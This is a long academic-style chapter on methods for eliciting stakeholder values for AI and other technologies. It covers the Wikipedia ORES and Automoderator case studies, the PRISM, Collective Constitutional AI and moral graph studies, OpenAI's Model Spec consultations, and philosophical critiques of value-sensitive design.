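Discussing concrete cases is another way to find out whether people understand a rule or value the same way. In *PolicyCraft*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this with 68 students in two university courses, who wrote rules for using generative AI in their classes. The researchers randomly split each class in two. One group used software that let them discuss and vote on particular cases and link these to the rules. The other used a version that only let them write, edit and discuss rules.

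| | With cases | Without cases |
|---|---|---|
| First course: rules with majority support | 14 of 19 (74%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Second course: rules with majority support | 8 of 11 (73%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |

The standard was strict, since votes for a rule had to exceed votes against it by more than half the size of the group. Students who used the cases also found it easier to understand why others agreed or disagreed.

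One draft rule allowed students to brainstorm with AI as long as the ideas were ultimately their own. A student added a case they thought was acceptable but the rule seemed to forbid. Other students agreed that it was acceptable, so the problem was the rule's wording, and they changed it. If they had disagreed about the case itself, rewording the rule would not have helped.

The version with cases also included AI assistants that helped students write cases and rules, so the cases may not fully explain its better results. The votes measured support, but members of a group can support the same rule and still interpret it differently. One instructor found the resulting rules more nuanced but more repetitive.

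The Wikipedia editors who tried Wikibench used a disputed edit to clarify what counted as damage. Their initial instructions were only to say whether a change "causes damage to the article or not". Then someone added more links to an article that already had too many. One editor thought the added links made the text harder to read and were therefore damaging, while another agreed that there were too many but didn't consider that damage. After a discussion, the editors decided to compare the article before and after a change, and not to call the change damaging if the article was neither better nor worse. A false statement still counted as damage, even if it was neatly formatted.

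A team could do the same with "privacy" by asking residents about a nurse who knocks and enters without waiting, a daughter who checks the virtual room at three in the morning, and a model that shows a visitor. Each person should judge the cases alone before seeing anyone else's answers. One of the editors worried that less experienced people might follow the "big guys" when everyone could see who had chosen which label.

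### A full case: Wikipedia's quality tools

The technology in *Keeping Community in the Loop* (Smith, Yu and colleagues, 2020) was ORES, a machine-learning service that predicts the quality of Wikipedia articles and of changes to them. Other software uses its predictions, for instance to highlight changes that may be vandalism. ORES had been online since 2015 and supported 42 language editions.

Smith and colleagues interviewed 16 people: four employees of the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia), an intern who had helped build ORES, two outside researchers, two volunteer developers and seven editors. The research team coded the transcripts, sorted the results into themes in meetings and kept recruiting in each group until new interviews added nothing important. The first author knew little about the subject at the start, which may have made it easier to notice what insiders take for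 granted.

Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES, was both a participant and an author. He helped plan the study and find participants but did not take part in the analysis or write the results. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that his involvement could still have given his views too much weight. They checked their interpretation by posting a draft on a Wikipedia discussion forum and made minor changes.

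They had expected different groups to emphasize different values but found no obvious conflict between groups. They identified five shared values and made 25 recommendations, some of which the table summarizes.

| Shared value | Something a participant said | Design implication |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the effort of maintaining Wikipedia | An editor uses color coding to find the changes that need attention | Show reviewers the most critical problems first |
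| Keep human judgement as the final authority | A developer would accept an accurate bot if someone had a "stop" button | Let people monitor the system and choose how cautious it is |
| Support different ways of working | An editor gave up a tool partly because it made earlier warnings slow to find | Let people adapt tools to their own priorities |
| Encourage positive engagement with diverse editors | A newcomer wanted an algorithm to explain what he had done wrong | Show which actions an algorithm took and how to contest them |
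| Establish trust in people and algorithms | An editor wanted to report the system's mistakes without having to understand how it works | Let trusted users give feedback on predictions |

The values conflicted. Software that undoes a bad change within seconds saves work, but it can discourage a newcomer who meant well. One developer suggested leaving some of these mistakes in place for half an hour or even a day. Halfaker had decided not to let ORES use people's past warnings, which he compared to a rap sheet. He estimated that this almost doubled the number of changes reviewers had to check. Smith and colleagues recommend that designers consider such choices even when they make the model less accurate.

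The interviews also show why the name of a value should be kept with the quotations behind it. "Human authority" covers at least two demands. The developer with the stop button would let a bot act alone until someone objected. An engineering director at the foundation said that the community wants people to make the final decisions about content. A bot that removes text automatically could satisfy the developer and still be unacceptable to people who want humans to make those decisions. Reducing effort is closer to a goal than to a value. Some volunteers may want it so that they have more time for writing, and others because they worry that nobody will catch the vandalism.

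The sample may also partly explain the agreement between groups. Smith and colleagues found it hard to recruit newcomers, and people who comment on a forum draft are likely to be established editors too. Someone who left Wikipedia after a bot removed her first contribution was unlikely to take part in either the interviews or the check.

### What has happened since

In 2023, Wikimedia announced that it would move the ORES models to a new system, Lift Wing, and shut down the old servers in early 2024. It also chose to develop a new model, Revert Risk, instead of improving the old ones. The ORES models were trained on editors' explicit judgements about whether a change was damaging and whether the person who made it meant well, while Revert Risk was trained on whether editors had undone similar past changes.

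Halfaker objected on a mailing list that the new model no longer separated intentional from unintentional damage. He asked whether he had missed a community discussion, and mentioned results, not yet published, in which the new model did significantly worse than the old ones on English Wikipedia. Luca Toscano, who was working on the move, answered that the old models were still available and that nobody had asked for work on them in almost two years. Chris, another team member, added that even after years of work, only about 33 of 330 wikis had the older models, whereas one general model could serve them all.

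Both sides could appeal to the value that Smith and colleagues call positive engagement with diverse editors. Halfaker wanted to protect newcomers who make honest mistakes, and the foundation's staff wanted to help language communities that had no model. The foundation couldn't tell from the value's name alone which goal to put first.

The 2024 Wikibench study compared ORES with Revert Risk on 757 changes that 12 editors had collected and labeled. Kuo and colleagues measured how likely each model was to score a damaging change higher than a harmless one. ORES scored 0.84 and Revert Risk 0.79, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The foundation's evaluation, which used past reverts as the correct answers, had favored Revert Risk.

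In one case, an editor had removed vandalism and the vandal kept undoing the repair. Revert Risk correctly predicted that someone would undo the repair, but the repair wasn't damaging. The foundation had treated reverts as judgements about edits, when a revert shows only that someone undid an edit. The comparison has limits, because Halfaker was also an author of this study and the editors warned that their sample didn't represent Wikipedia as a whole. The comparison also covers only the English edition, so it provides no evidence about the languages that ORES never reached.

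*ORES-Inspect* (Levonian, Halfaker and Terveen, 2024) describes a tool that editors can use to look for patterns of mistakes, such as whether ORES misjudges newcomers more often than experienced editors. The paper includes plans for the tool but no results from such an audit. ORES's predictions are still in use. In February 2026, a bug report on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's task tracker, noted that they had stopped working as a filter for recent changes.

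The foundation has also built Automoderator, which uses the Revert Risk model to undo likely vandalism automatically. In *Automoderator as an Example of Community-Driven Development*, Lo and Walton (2024) report that each language edition has to ask for the software, and that the edition's administrators can adjust it or switch it off. Before the launch, volunteers could use a spreadsheet to compare their judgements with the software's output. Five editions were using Automoderator when Lo and Walton wrote.

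Lo and Walton say the team learned to value accuracy, transparency and human control from the successes and failures of bots that volunteers had built. This gives the 2020 interviews some independent support, since people studying what had worked in practice also arrived at human control. But they mean control through a stop button, so an editor who thinks a person should decide about every change would still object.

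An entry on Wikimedia Phabricator estimates that about 1% of Automoderator's actions at one setting would be mistakes. For an older bot, it suggests measuring mistakes by counting how often another user restored a change the bot had undone. That count would miss a newcomer's good contribution if the bot undid it, she gave up, and nobody else noticed. Several participants in the 2020 study were worried about this harm.

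More recently, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using large language models to generate new articles, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*. The editors who supported it may have been thinking mainly of invented citations, even though the guideline could easily be read as another defense of human authority. A researcher could find out by asking the editors whether they would still object if every citation were correct.

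## Finding out what people value when the product is a general AI model

People who use a general AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, have no shared example to discuss, whereas Wikipedia editors who disagreed about what counted as damage could look at the same article. One user may want help with a eulogy, another with a tax return and a third with a divorce. The developer has to choose default behavior for all of them and can't interview each one. Methods for finding out what they value therefore have to work for thousands of participants, and they lose context as a result. A nursing home resident can tell an interviewer that she doesn't want her family to know who visits her, but a form with a hundred statements about AI only lets her agree that AI should respect privacy.

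LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that it gets harder to make an AI system serve human values as the system becomes more general, spreads to more settings and affects a wider variety of people. If "human values" means whatever everyone accepts, the set shrinks with each person. A rough calculation shows how fast. Suppose that each person has a 99% chance of accepting a detailed rule, whatever the others think. The chance that everyone accepts it is then:

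- 100 people: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%
- 1,000 people: 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%

LaCroix concludes that only very abstract values, such as justice or welfare, could apply to everyone, and that these are too general to determine what a system should do. Developers can adopt a rule that most people accept and let users change some settings, so they don't need unanimous agreement. But anyone looking for broad agreement will still be tempted to use abstract words.

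People can use the same word for a value and mean different things by it. In an example from *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025), one person defends a polluting factory because its jobs are good for the community, and another opposes it because pollution is bad for the community. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) adds that guidelines for AI often describe values so vaguely that developers have to interpret them. Developers who collected only the words have to guess what people meant.

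In 2023 and 2024, researchers tried three main ways of asking large numbers of people about their values. They had people rate a model's replies, vote on rules for it, or explain what matters in a hard case.

### Rating replies

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described in their own words how an AI model should behave, then scored the importance of qualities such as factuality and creativity. Most then held six conversations with AI models. Two could be about anything, two were about something important to the participant, and two were about something controversial in the participant's community or country.

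Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-scoring model. Afterwards, the participant wrote about what had been good, bad or missing. The researchers collected 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies from 21 models. Participants took 70 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, which came to only about £16,000 in total.

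People's survey answers about what was important only weakly predicted the reasons they gave for choosing a particular reply. Kirk and colleagues caution that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain some of the mismatch. The mismatch is still a good reason for developers to collect reactions to actual replies as well as opinions about AI in general.

No model was most people's favorite. Among the American participants, the most popular model had a 45% chance of getting the top score when it appeared with three others, compared with the 25% expected from chance. The 45% figure may overstate the disagreement, because someone who gives one reply 91 and another 90 would probably be happy with either.

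The results also depended on who did the rating. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall. In another comparison, small samples of participants chose a model for everyone. Compared with the models that representative samples chose, those chosen by samples of 100 white participants did better on average for the whole population but worse for people who were not white, which a developer looking only at the average would miss.

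Researchers can learn little from a score about the value behind it. Suppose a religious person and an atheist each ask a model whether God exists, and both give its reply 30 out of 100. One may dislike the model's refusal to take a side, and the other may find its tone condescending. The written comments, which averaged 29 words, can help researchers tell these reasons apart. PRISM also links every score to the person's description of a good AI model, so researchers could look for two people who both asked for honesty and check whether they reacted differently to similar replies.

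The models in PRISM are now old, and the researchers prompted them to reply in 50 words or fewer, which leaves little room for a careful answer about abortion or war. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers. The model rankings are mainly of historical interest, but the method of linking scores, comments and personal descriptions is still useful.

### Voting on rules

Constitutional AI trains a model on its own comparisons of possible replies, which it makes using written principles called a constitution. The company Anthropic had used principles chosen by its staff. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead asked 1,002 American adults to propose and choose the principles.

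Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and other unsuitable entries, which left 275 statements.

Software divided the participants into two groups with different opinions. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of people who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other:

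score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

A statement needed a score of at least about 0.72 to be included in the constitution. If 86% of each group agreed with a statement, it scored 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 and was included. If 95% of group A but only 60% of group B agreed, the score was 0.57, too low for inclusion. If group A were twice as large as group B, 83% of all participants would have agreed with that rejected statement.

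*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula does protect the smaller opinion group, but only because the software has recognized it as a group. A religious minority that makes up 3% of both groups could unanimously reject a statement and hardly affect its score.

Huang and colleagues then had to turn the statements into training instructions. They combined a request for "thoughtful and truthful answers" with a request for information "in an honest manner", and changed "AI should be respectful" into an instruction to choose the "most respectful" response. They tried to change as little as possible and had several people check how the statements were merged. Even so, someone who asks for respect may only want the model not to be rude, but a model that always chooses the most respectful reply could become too deferential.

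About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described good behavior instead of forbidding bad behavior. The researchers trained one model with each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model with the public constitution showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. The two models did about equally well in language and mathematics.

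The word "objective" covered two kinds of behavior. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political questions, however, the model with the public constitution was more likely to decline to give an opinion. Huang and colleagues consider this consistent, since the moon landing question has a scientific answer and the political questions do not. Participants may have wanted this distinction, but we can't tell from their votes. Some may have wanted the model to state whatever the evidence supported, and others may have wanted it to stay out of arguments.

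Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely models trained this way follow specific principles. The votes also didn't show how to resolve conflicts between principles, so that was left to the model.

### Interviewing people about a hard case

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) criticize voting on statements such as "The AI should be fun." They doubt that everyone who agrees with such a statement holds the same value, or that the statement expresses a value at all. Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, starts with what a person pays attention to when making a choice.

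In one approach, something counts as a value only if it matters for its own sake. Suppose you are choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend in. You check that it is open only because you need somewhere to eat. You may also look for a place where the two of you can talk intimately, which reflects something you care about in friendship.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method with 500 people chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation:

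1. Each participant picked one of three difficult questions that someone might ask an AI model. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and the third concerned the weapons used in the January 6 riot.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 asked what the model should consider in its reply. If the participant answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing lay behind it. It could also ask for a personal story or about someone the participant admired.
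3. The chatbot wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant could edit it.
4. The participant read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a person moved from one value to another. For each story, the participant said whether the person had become wiser.
5. Software merged similar cards and linked the rest according to these judgements.

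The result was a moral graph, a network of 85 values and 100 links. To find the values that participants considered wisest, the researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages by the links between them. If one participant judges value A wiser than value B, and another judges value D wiser than A, the first judgment also raises D's score.

Three hypothetical cards that could all go under the heading of honesty show why this format is useful. One person pays attention to how strong the evidence is, another to how the listener might misunderstand, and a third to whether the words feel true to who they are. Developers could train a model to state its uncertainty for the first person and to phrase things more carefully for the second, but what a chatbot could do for the third is much less clear.

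About 97% of participants ended up with a values card, the typical participant took 15 minutes, and 89% felt that the process represented them well. But people can feel well represented by a flattering description that GPT-4 wrote. The stories also encouraged agreement, because the researchers designed them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the results.

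Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether a card written for one question was useful for another. Participants selected cards from their own question 38.2% of the time and cards from other questions 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the values apply to new situations. It could also mean that the cards were too general, since a card about helping people think clearly suits almost any conversation.

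The cards are more useful than the graph for identifying values. Asking which of two values is wiser already begins to settle which one should guide the model, a question that belongs to the later ethical judgement. A developer can use the cards now and leave the ranking until then.

### Public views and OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behavior and proposed rules. That August, it published the results of another project in *Collective alignment* (2025).

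About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could write in their native language. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own. Because everyone responded to prepared replies, participants were easier to compare than in PRISM, where they chose their own topics.

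To find out where the public disagreed with its Model Spec, OpenAI had an AI model rank the same replies according to the Spec. People agreed with this ranking about 80% of the time. If that figure refers to pairs of replies, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness, and the disagreements were mostly about political or sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

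A gap might mean that participants rejected a rule, or that they accepted it but disliked how the ranking model had interpreted it. OpenAI's example is a rule that models should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which readers could apply in different ways. The company therefore separated proposals to clarify the wording from proposals to change a principle. This resembles the distinction between people who mean different things by a word and people who really disagree.

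OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes, postponed others and rejected the rest because of its principles or practical difficulties. Its staff also considered risks that a participant looking at a single conversation might miss, such as someone using a permissive rule to manipulate people on a large scale. That is a sensible reason not to follow the rankings automatically. A more serious weakness is that OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, and it admits that its interpretation may not match what they intended. It could have asked a few dozen of them whether each new rule matched what they meant.

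In March 2026, OpenAI still planned to consult the public, and *our approach to the model spec* listed collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in. On October 29, the company reorganized the Spec around five values: fidelity to people's intentions, minimal harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models also need to understand people's intentions and values when their instructions don't cover a situation. It says that models should serve what people value, within the company's limits, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of what that is.

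This moves some of the interpretation from the developer to the model, which must infer what each user wants during the conversation. The model has an advantage over a survey because it has information about what the user is trying to do. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection of the Model Spec explains how earlier conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences.

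Instructions are also better evidence of what people value than clicks are, since people usually mean what they ask for. But an instruction often states a goal without the value behind it. A daughter who tells a model to summarize her mother's messages may want to find out whether her mother is lonely. The mother, an indirect stakeholder, has given no instruction. OpenAI says care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, so the model should consider her, but it can only guess what she would want.

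The names of the five values, like those on other value lists, can mean different things. A user who asks a model to write his job application may feel that it supports his agency by helping him get the job, while someone else may think it would support his agency more by teaching him to write. Good examples in the Spec could show which meaning OpenAI intends. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. If that is right, readers could agree with every example and still interpret the values differently.

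### Starting with a reply that went wrong

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) studied only 12 people so they could capture context that larger studies can lose. The participants came from engineering, the social sciences and the humanities, and used AI models as research assistants. For two weeks before the workshops, they could keep a "misalignment diary" of moments when a model's response didn't fit the situation. They recorded what they had asked for, what went wrong, what they did about it and whether that helped.

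Participants then joined one of four workshops of about three hours each. They discussed what had happened and why it mattered before they named the values at stake. The researchers gave them no list of values, to avoid influencing their answers. Afterwards, participants used pictures and metaphors to imagine how they might correct a model. One compared the work to herding goats, because a few rogue answers can wander off and ruin everything.

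Many complaints were about ordinary mistakes, such as invented sources or code that didn't work. Others involved values that would have been hard to anticipate. One participant asked about movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another asked for advice on research with people in mental distress, and the model suggested that excluding people in crisis didn't fit a "lived experience" approach. The participant found this suggestion ethically problematic and wanted to work carefully with vulnerable people. In a survey, the participant and the model's developers might both have agreed that research should respect lived experience.

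Participants named scientific values such as integrity and reliability, and personal ones such as sustainability and care for other people. Arzberger and colleagues noticed that values concerning the model often served values concerning people. For example, a researcher may want a transparent model because she wants to do her work with integrity. Better explanations from the model would help her only if they let her check the work.

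Participants also disagreed about how much they wanted to correct the model. Some suggested sliders for choosing between values, or a map showing which parts of the world an answer drew on. Others preferred to use the model less or not at all. A company that studies only conversations will have trouble learning about the second group, because people who have stopped using a model no longer have conversations to study.

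The researchers found participants through their own academic networks, so the study is weak evidence of how common these values are. Participants often struggled to connect a bad reply with a value, even with help and several hours to think. The researchers mainly analyzed the diaries and other materials participants produced, and used the transcripts only to clarify those materials, so they may have missed differences that came up in conversation. No one has shown that this method could work for millions of users, but a company could ask a small random sample of users to explain a reply they disliked, then interview some of them.

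### AI as interviewer, analyst and stand-in

Chatbots can make interviews much cheaper. At 15 minutes each, 500 interviews would take a human interviewer 125 hours, not counting the time to arrange them. Klingefjord and colleagues showed that a chatbot can get most people to say more than a slogan and can ask sensible follow-up questions. Its high approval figures don't show that it understood people as well as a human interviewer would. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot or a human and check which set of cards better predicts what participants choose in a new case.

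An AI interviewer also tends to reuse certain words across conversations, such as "autonomy", and may write them on the cards of people who would never use them. The cards of two people with different concerns can then look alike. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping each person's own words on the card and having a second model, or preferably a person, look for another interpretation.

AI models can also analyze what people have written. In the 2025 project, OpenAI compared two ways of turning participants' answers into proposed changes to the Model Spec. In one, an AI model searched for disagreements, proposed changes and tested whether they brought the Spec's ranking closer to the participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the material and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them.

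OpenAI found that the researcher could reason in ways the automated method couldn't reliably match. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognize an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The automated method could process far more material. Two versions of it, one reading large batches and the other reading single conversations, produced many of the same proposals. The results were therefore fairly consistent, but both versions could share the same mistake, as two human coders could.

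This comparison doesn't establish how often AI and human analysts agree in general, and newer models may do better than those from 2025. A team can measure agreement on its own material by having a person and a model interpret the same 50 answers separately. It should then ask the people who wrote the answers about some of the disagreements, because the human analyst may be the one who is wrong.

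The riskiest way to use AI to find out what people value is to have models answer in place of stakeholders. In the survey on values for AI, the most consistent models' answers agreed more with those of practitioners than with those of the American public. Angelina Wang and colleagues (2025) found that models answering as members of a demographic group tend to make its members seem more alike than they are.

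This would be a serious problem even if the model reproduced the most common answer. Suppose that 60 out of 100 nursing home residents want their families to receive fall alerts and 40 don't. If the team prompts a model 100 times to answer as a typical resident, almost every answer might be yes. The team would identify the majority's view correctly but wrongly conclude that hardly anyone disagrees. The team would also be unlikely to learn about the resident who objects because her son-in-law looks at the screen.

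Simulated participants are still useful for trying out a questionnaire. If a model interprets a question in two ways, some people probably will too. Kirk and colleagues suggest also using real people's answers to adjust AI judges so that they reflect a more diverse group. In both cases, the team still has to ask people what they value.

### Noticing that one word has two meanings

Two people might both want an AI model to be honest, but one might mean that it should admit when it is unsure, and the other that it should stop softening bad news. A developer is more likely to notice this difference with some methods of finding out what people value than with others.

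| Approach | What each person does | What the developer keeps | Would the difference show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Rates replies in their own conversations | Scores, comments and a personal profile | Partly. The scores may differ, and the comments may explain why |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Votes on short statements | Statements that both opinion groups support | No. Both people vote for honesty |
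| Moral graph elicitation | Explains what matters in a hard case | Cards listing what people pay attention to | Yes, unless the software merges the two cards |
| OpenAI's 2025 project | Ranks replies to a prepared prompt and explains why | Rankings, explanations and criteria | Yes, if the replies separate the two meanings and someone compares the explanations |
| Diaries and workshops | Describes a reply that went wrong and discusses why it mattered | The incident and the values at stake | Yes, but only among a few people |

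Interviews and diaries are the best ways to discover a meaning that the developer hasn't thought of. Rankings are better for finding out how many people share that meaning, provided the developer writes replies that distinguish it from the others. Votes are useful mainly for choosing which words to investigate, and a word that everyone supports deserves the closest look.

A developer could combine these methods. After a vote in favor of honesty, it could interview 30 or 40 people about times when a model seemed dishonest. If the two meanings came up, it could write a case in which they lead to different replies. For example, a user might ask whether her plan to open a bakery will work. One reply gently says that the plan looks risky and explains how uncertain this judgement is, while the other flatly says that the bakery will fail. A larger group could then rank the two replies and explain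 their rankings.

Even then, some people will choose the first reply because it is kinder, so the developer needs a second version in which the uncertain reply is the blunt one. People who switch care mostly about tone, while those who choose the uncertain reply both times probably want the model to admit what it doesn't know.

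## Handing the results to an ethical framework

A developer who learns that most users want blunt answers about their bakery plans still has to decide whether the model should give them. To get from the research to a decision, the developer needs an argument like this:

1. Most users value blunt answers.
2. A model ought to give users what they value unless there is a good reason not to.
3. There is no good reason not to in this case.
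4. Therefore, the model ought to give blunt answers.

Research on users' values supports only the first line. Writers on design often use the term "naturalistic fallacy" for a jump from the first line to the last. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of the field, explains that values aren't justified just because people hold them.

It is usually reasonable to assume that what stakeholders value is good for them, since people tend to know their own lives better than designers do. But there are many exceptions. *Scaffolding solution oriented ethical design reflection* mentions addictive games and "smart vapes", which people may want even though they are bad for them in the long run. Even a complete list of what stakeholders value can also leave out something important that the design could harm.

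### The criticisms of value-sensitive design

In 2010, the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued that value-sensitive design gives designers no method for telling genuine moral values from "mere preferences, wishes, and whims". If a value is whatever people consider important, a resident's wish to keep her visitors private and a manager's wish for a stylish dashboard may both count as values. A team can follow value-sensitive design carefully and still have no reason to put one before the other.

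Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) develop this criticism in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*. The method's developers once defended the idea that some values are universal and that this fact can guide design. Jacobs and Huldtgren object that even if psychologists proved that everyone on Earth values privacy, this wouldn't show that people should value it, or how much safety they should give up for it.

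Jacobs and Huldtgren want designers to add an ethical theory, preferably a "mid-level" one. They think very general principles, such as producing the most happiness, are too abstract to settle practical questions. People who reason from one settled case to the next still need some principle to decide which similarities matter. A mid-level theory has a few principles, and people must follow each one unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. The best-known example is Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's four principles for medicine, from which AI4People took most of its five.

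A team makes such a principle concrete by stating who must do what, to whom and when. For example, it could turn "respect autonomy" into "staff leave the fall detector off at night if a resident who understands the risk has refused it". A utilitarian and a follower of Kant could both accept this rule for different reasons, and a designer could apply it without studying either philosophy.

However, another team member may want to add "unless she has fallen twice this year" to the rule. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge the criticism that people specify and balance the same principles very differently. *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* adds that moral rules work well in typical cases and fail in unusual ones. Either version of the rule would be hard to apply to a resident who understands the risk in the morning but is confused by evening. A mid-level theory therefore helps people state their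 reasons in terms that others can dispute, but they still have to decide how to specify and balance the principles.

In *Moving from value sensitive design to virtuous practice design*, Reijers and Gordijn (2019) propose starting from virtues instead of values. They argue that value-sensitive design risks either recording mere preferences or relying on an arbitrary list of values. They also think it focuses too much on the product and neglects training, laws and professional conduct. In their alternative, researchers collect stories from the people who make, use or regulate a technology. The researchers then judge the practices described by virtues such as empathy and justice, and recommend changes to the practices as well as to the technology.

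Their example is military drones. They suggest giving pilots a legal right to refuse certain orders if the pilots can justify the refusal in court. This is a good argument for looking beyond the product, because no change to a pilot's screen would create such a right. They also suggest putting mobile control centers in vehicles inside the combat zone. This might give pilots a better sense of what their weapons do, but it would also put them in more danger. A team can't work out from the virtue of empathy how much danger is acceptable.

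### The replies

In *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design*, Umbrello (2020) replies that Reijers and Gordijn criticize an outdated version of value-sensitive design. Designers have already combined the method with just war theory for a missile control interface, and with care ethics for robots that look after elderly people. The method's founders now commit to human well-being, justice and dignity as universal values. Umbrello also points out that designers already collect stories through value scenarios and interviews, and complains that Reijers and Gordijn give engineers too little practical direction.

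Other defenders see the lack of a fixed theory as an advantage. Batya Friedman and David Hendry, whose 2019 book sets out the method, say that moral debate is "rife with disagreement", so a method tied to one theory would lose everyone who rejects that theory. According to Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?*, researchers in this tradition at Delft University of Technology check whether stakeholders' values are morally acceptable.

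Umbrello shows that value-sensitive design is compatible with a moral theory and overlaps a good deal with the proposed alternative. This doesn't answer Manders-Huits's complaint that designers can follow the method without justifying their choices. Umbrello concedes that the method isn't based on a single moral theory. The three universal values help a little, since a team could use them to reject a design that humiliates people. But they don't settle a dispute between a resident who wants the fall detector off and a daughter who wants it on, because both can appeal to well-being.

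Few teams seem to fill the gap themselves. *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence* (Cociancig and Heuer, 2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied the method to AI, and only two took their values from a stated ethical theory. The share may be higher in practice, because the review excluded studies that had altered the method, some of which may have added a theory.

Cociancig and Heuer also give a reason to be cautious about Jacobs and Huldtgren's remedy. They found that, in practice, stating a theory only replaced the usual value list with another list and a ranking. A team that adopts a theory at the start can therefore take the same shortcut as a team that uses a ready-made list.

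Value-sensitive design doesn't justify anything by itself, as its critics say, but designers can add a justification without giving up the method, as its defenders say. Neither Umbrello nor Jacobs and Huldtgren compare products designed with and without a stated theory, so their papers provide no evidence about whether stating one leads to better products.

### Rights, consequences and character

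Suppose a resident wants her daughter's view of the room switched off while a carer washes her. Most moral theories would support her. She has a right to decide who knows about her body, there is little risk while a carer is in the room, and a considerate daughter wouldn't want to watch.

It is harder to agree about a resident who refuses the fall detector at night. Suppose 100 residents refuse it, and switching it on anyway would save three of them from lying on the floor all night after a fall but make the other 97 feel watched. Someone who judges by consequences has to weigh three serious harms against 97 smaller ones, and could reasonably decide either way. Someone who starts from rights will say that a resident who understands the risk may refuse, even if refusing leads to more harm overall.

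Thinking about character draws attention to how the staff behave. A nurse who secretly switches the detector on is dishonest, and one who never mentions it again may be careless. A good nurse might offer an emergency button and ask again after a fall. The care ethics that Aimee van Wynsberghe uses for healthcare robots is similar. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* lists its four elements as attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness. These are useful for training nurses, but the software still needs a default setting for the night, and two attentive nurses might choose different defaults.

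A team can use all three approaches even though they sometimes lead to different conclusions. Rights are most useful for setting limits, and consequences for making sure the team notices everyone's gains and losses. Character is the best guide to how people should act around the product. When the approaches conflict, the team should tell whoever makes the decision.

### Values that demean other people

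Suppose a resident wants the system to show which carer is coming because she doesn't want Black carers in her room. The researcher should record this value like any other, because the designers need to know how residents might use a display with carers' names and photographs. The researcher should also interview the carers, because the display will affect them too.

The researcher should ask the resident why, as with any other statement. If the resident is hard of hearing and can't follow a new carer's accent, the home can help with that. If the reason is race, the researcher should write that down rather than relabel it as "comfort" or "choice".

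On a rights view, the carers' claim to equal treatment rules out granting this wish, however many residents share it. Simply counting satisfied people could favour granting it in a home with many prejudiced residents. The utilitarian economist John Harsanyi avoided such results by excluding malicious preferences from the sum. But someone must then decide which preferences are malicious, and the number of people who hold a preference can't settle that.

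### Wants that have shrunk

People sometimes reduce their wants to fit what they can get. Philosophers call the results adaptive preferences, and Jon Elster compared them to the fable of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. A resident may say she doesn't mind waiting 40 minutes after she rings for help. If nobody has ever come sooner, her answer is poor evidence that a quick response doesn't matter to her.

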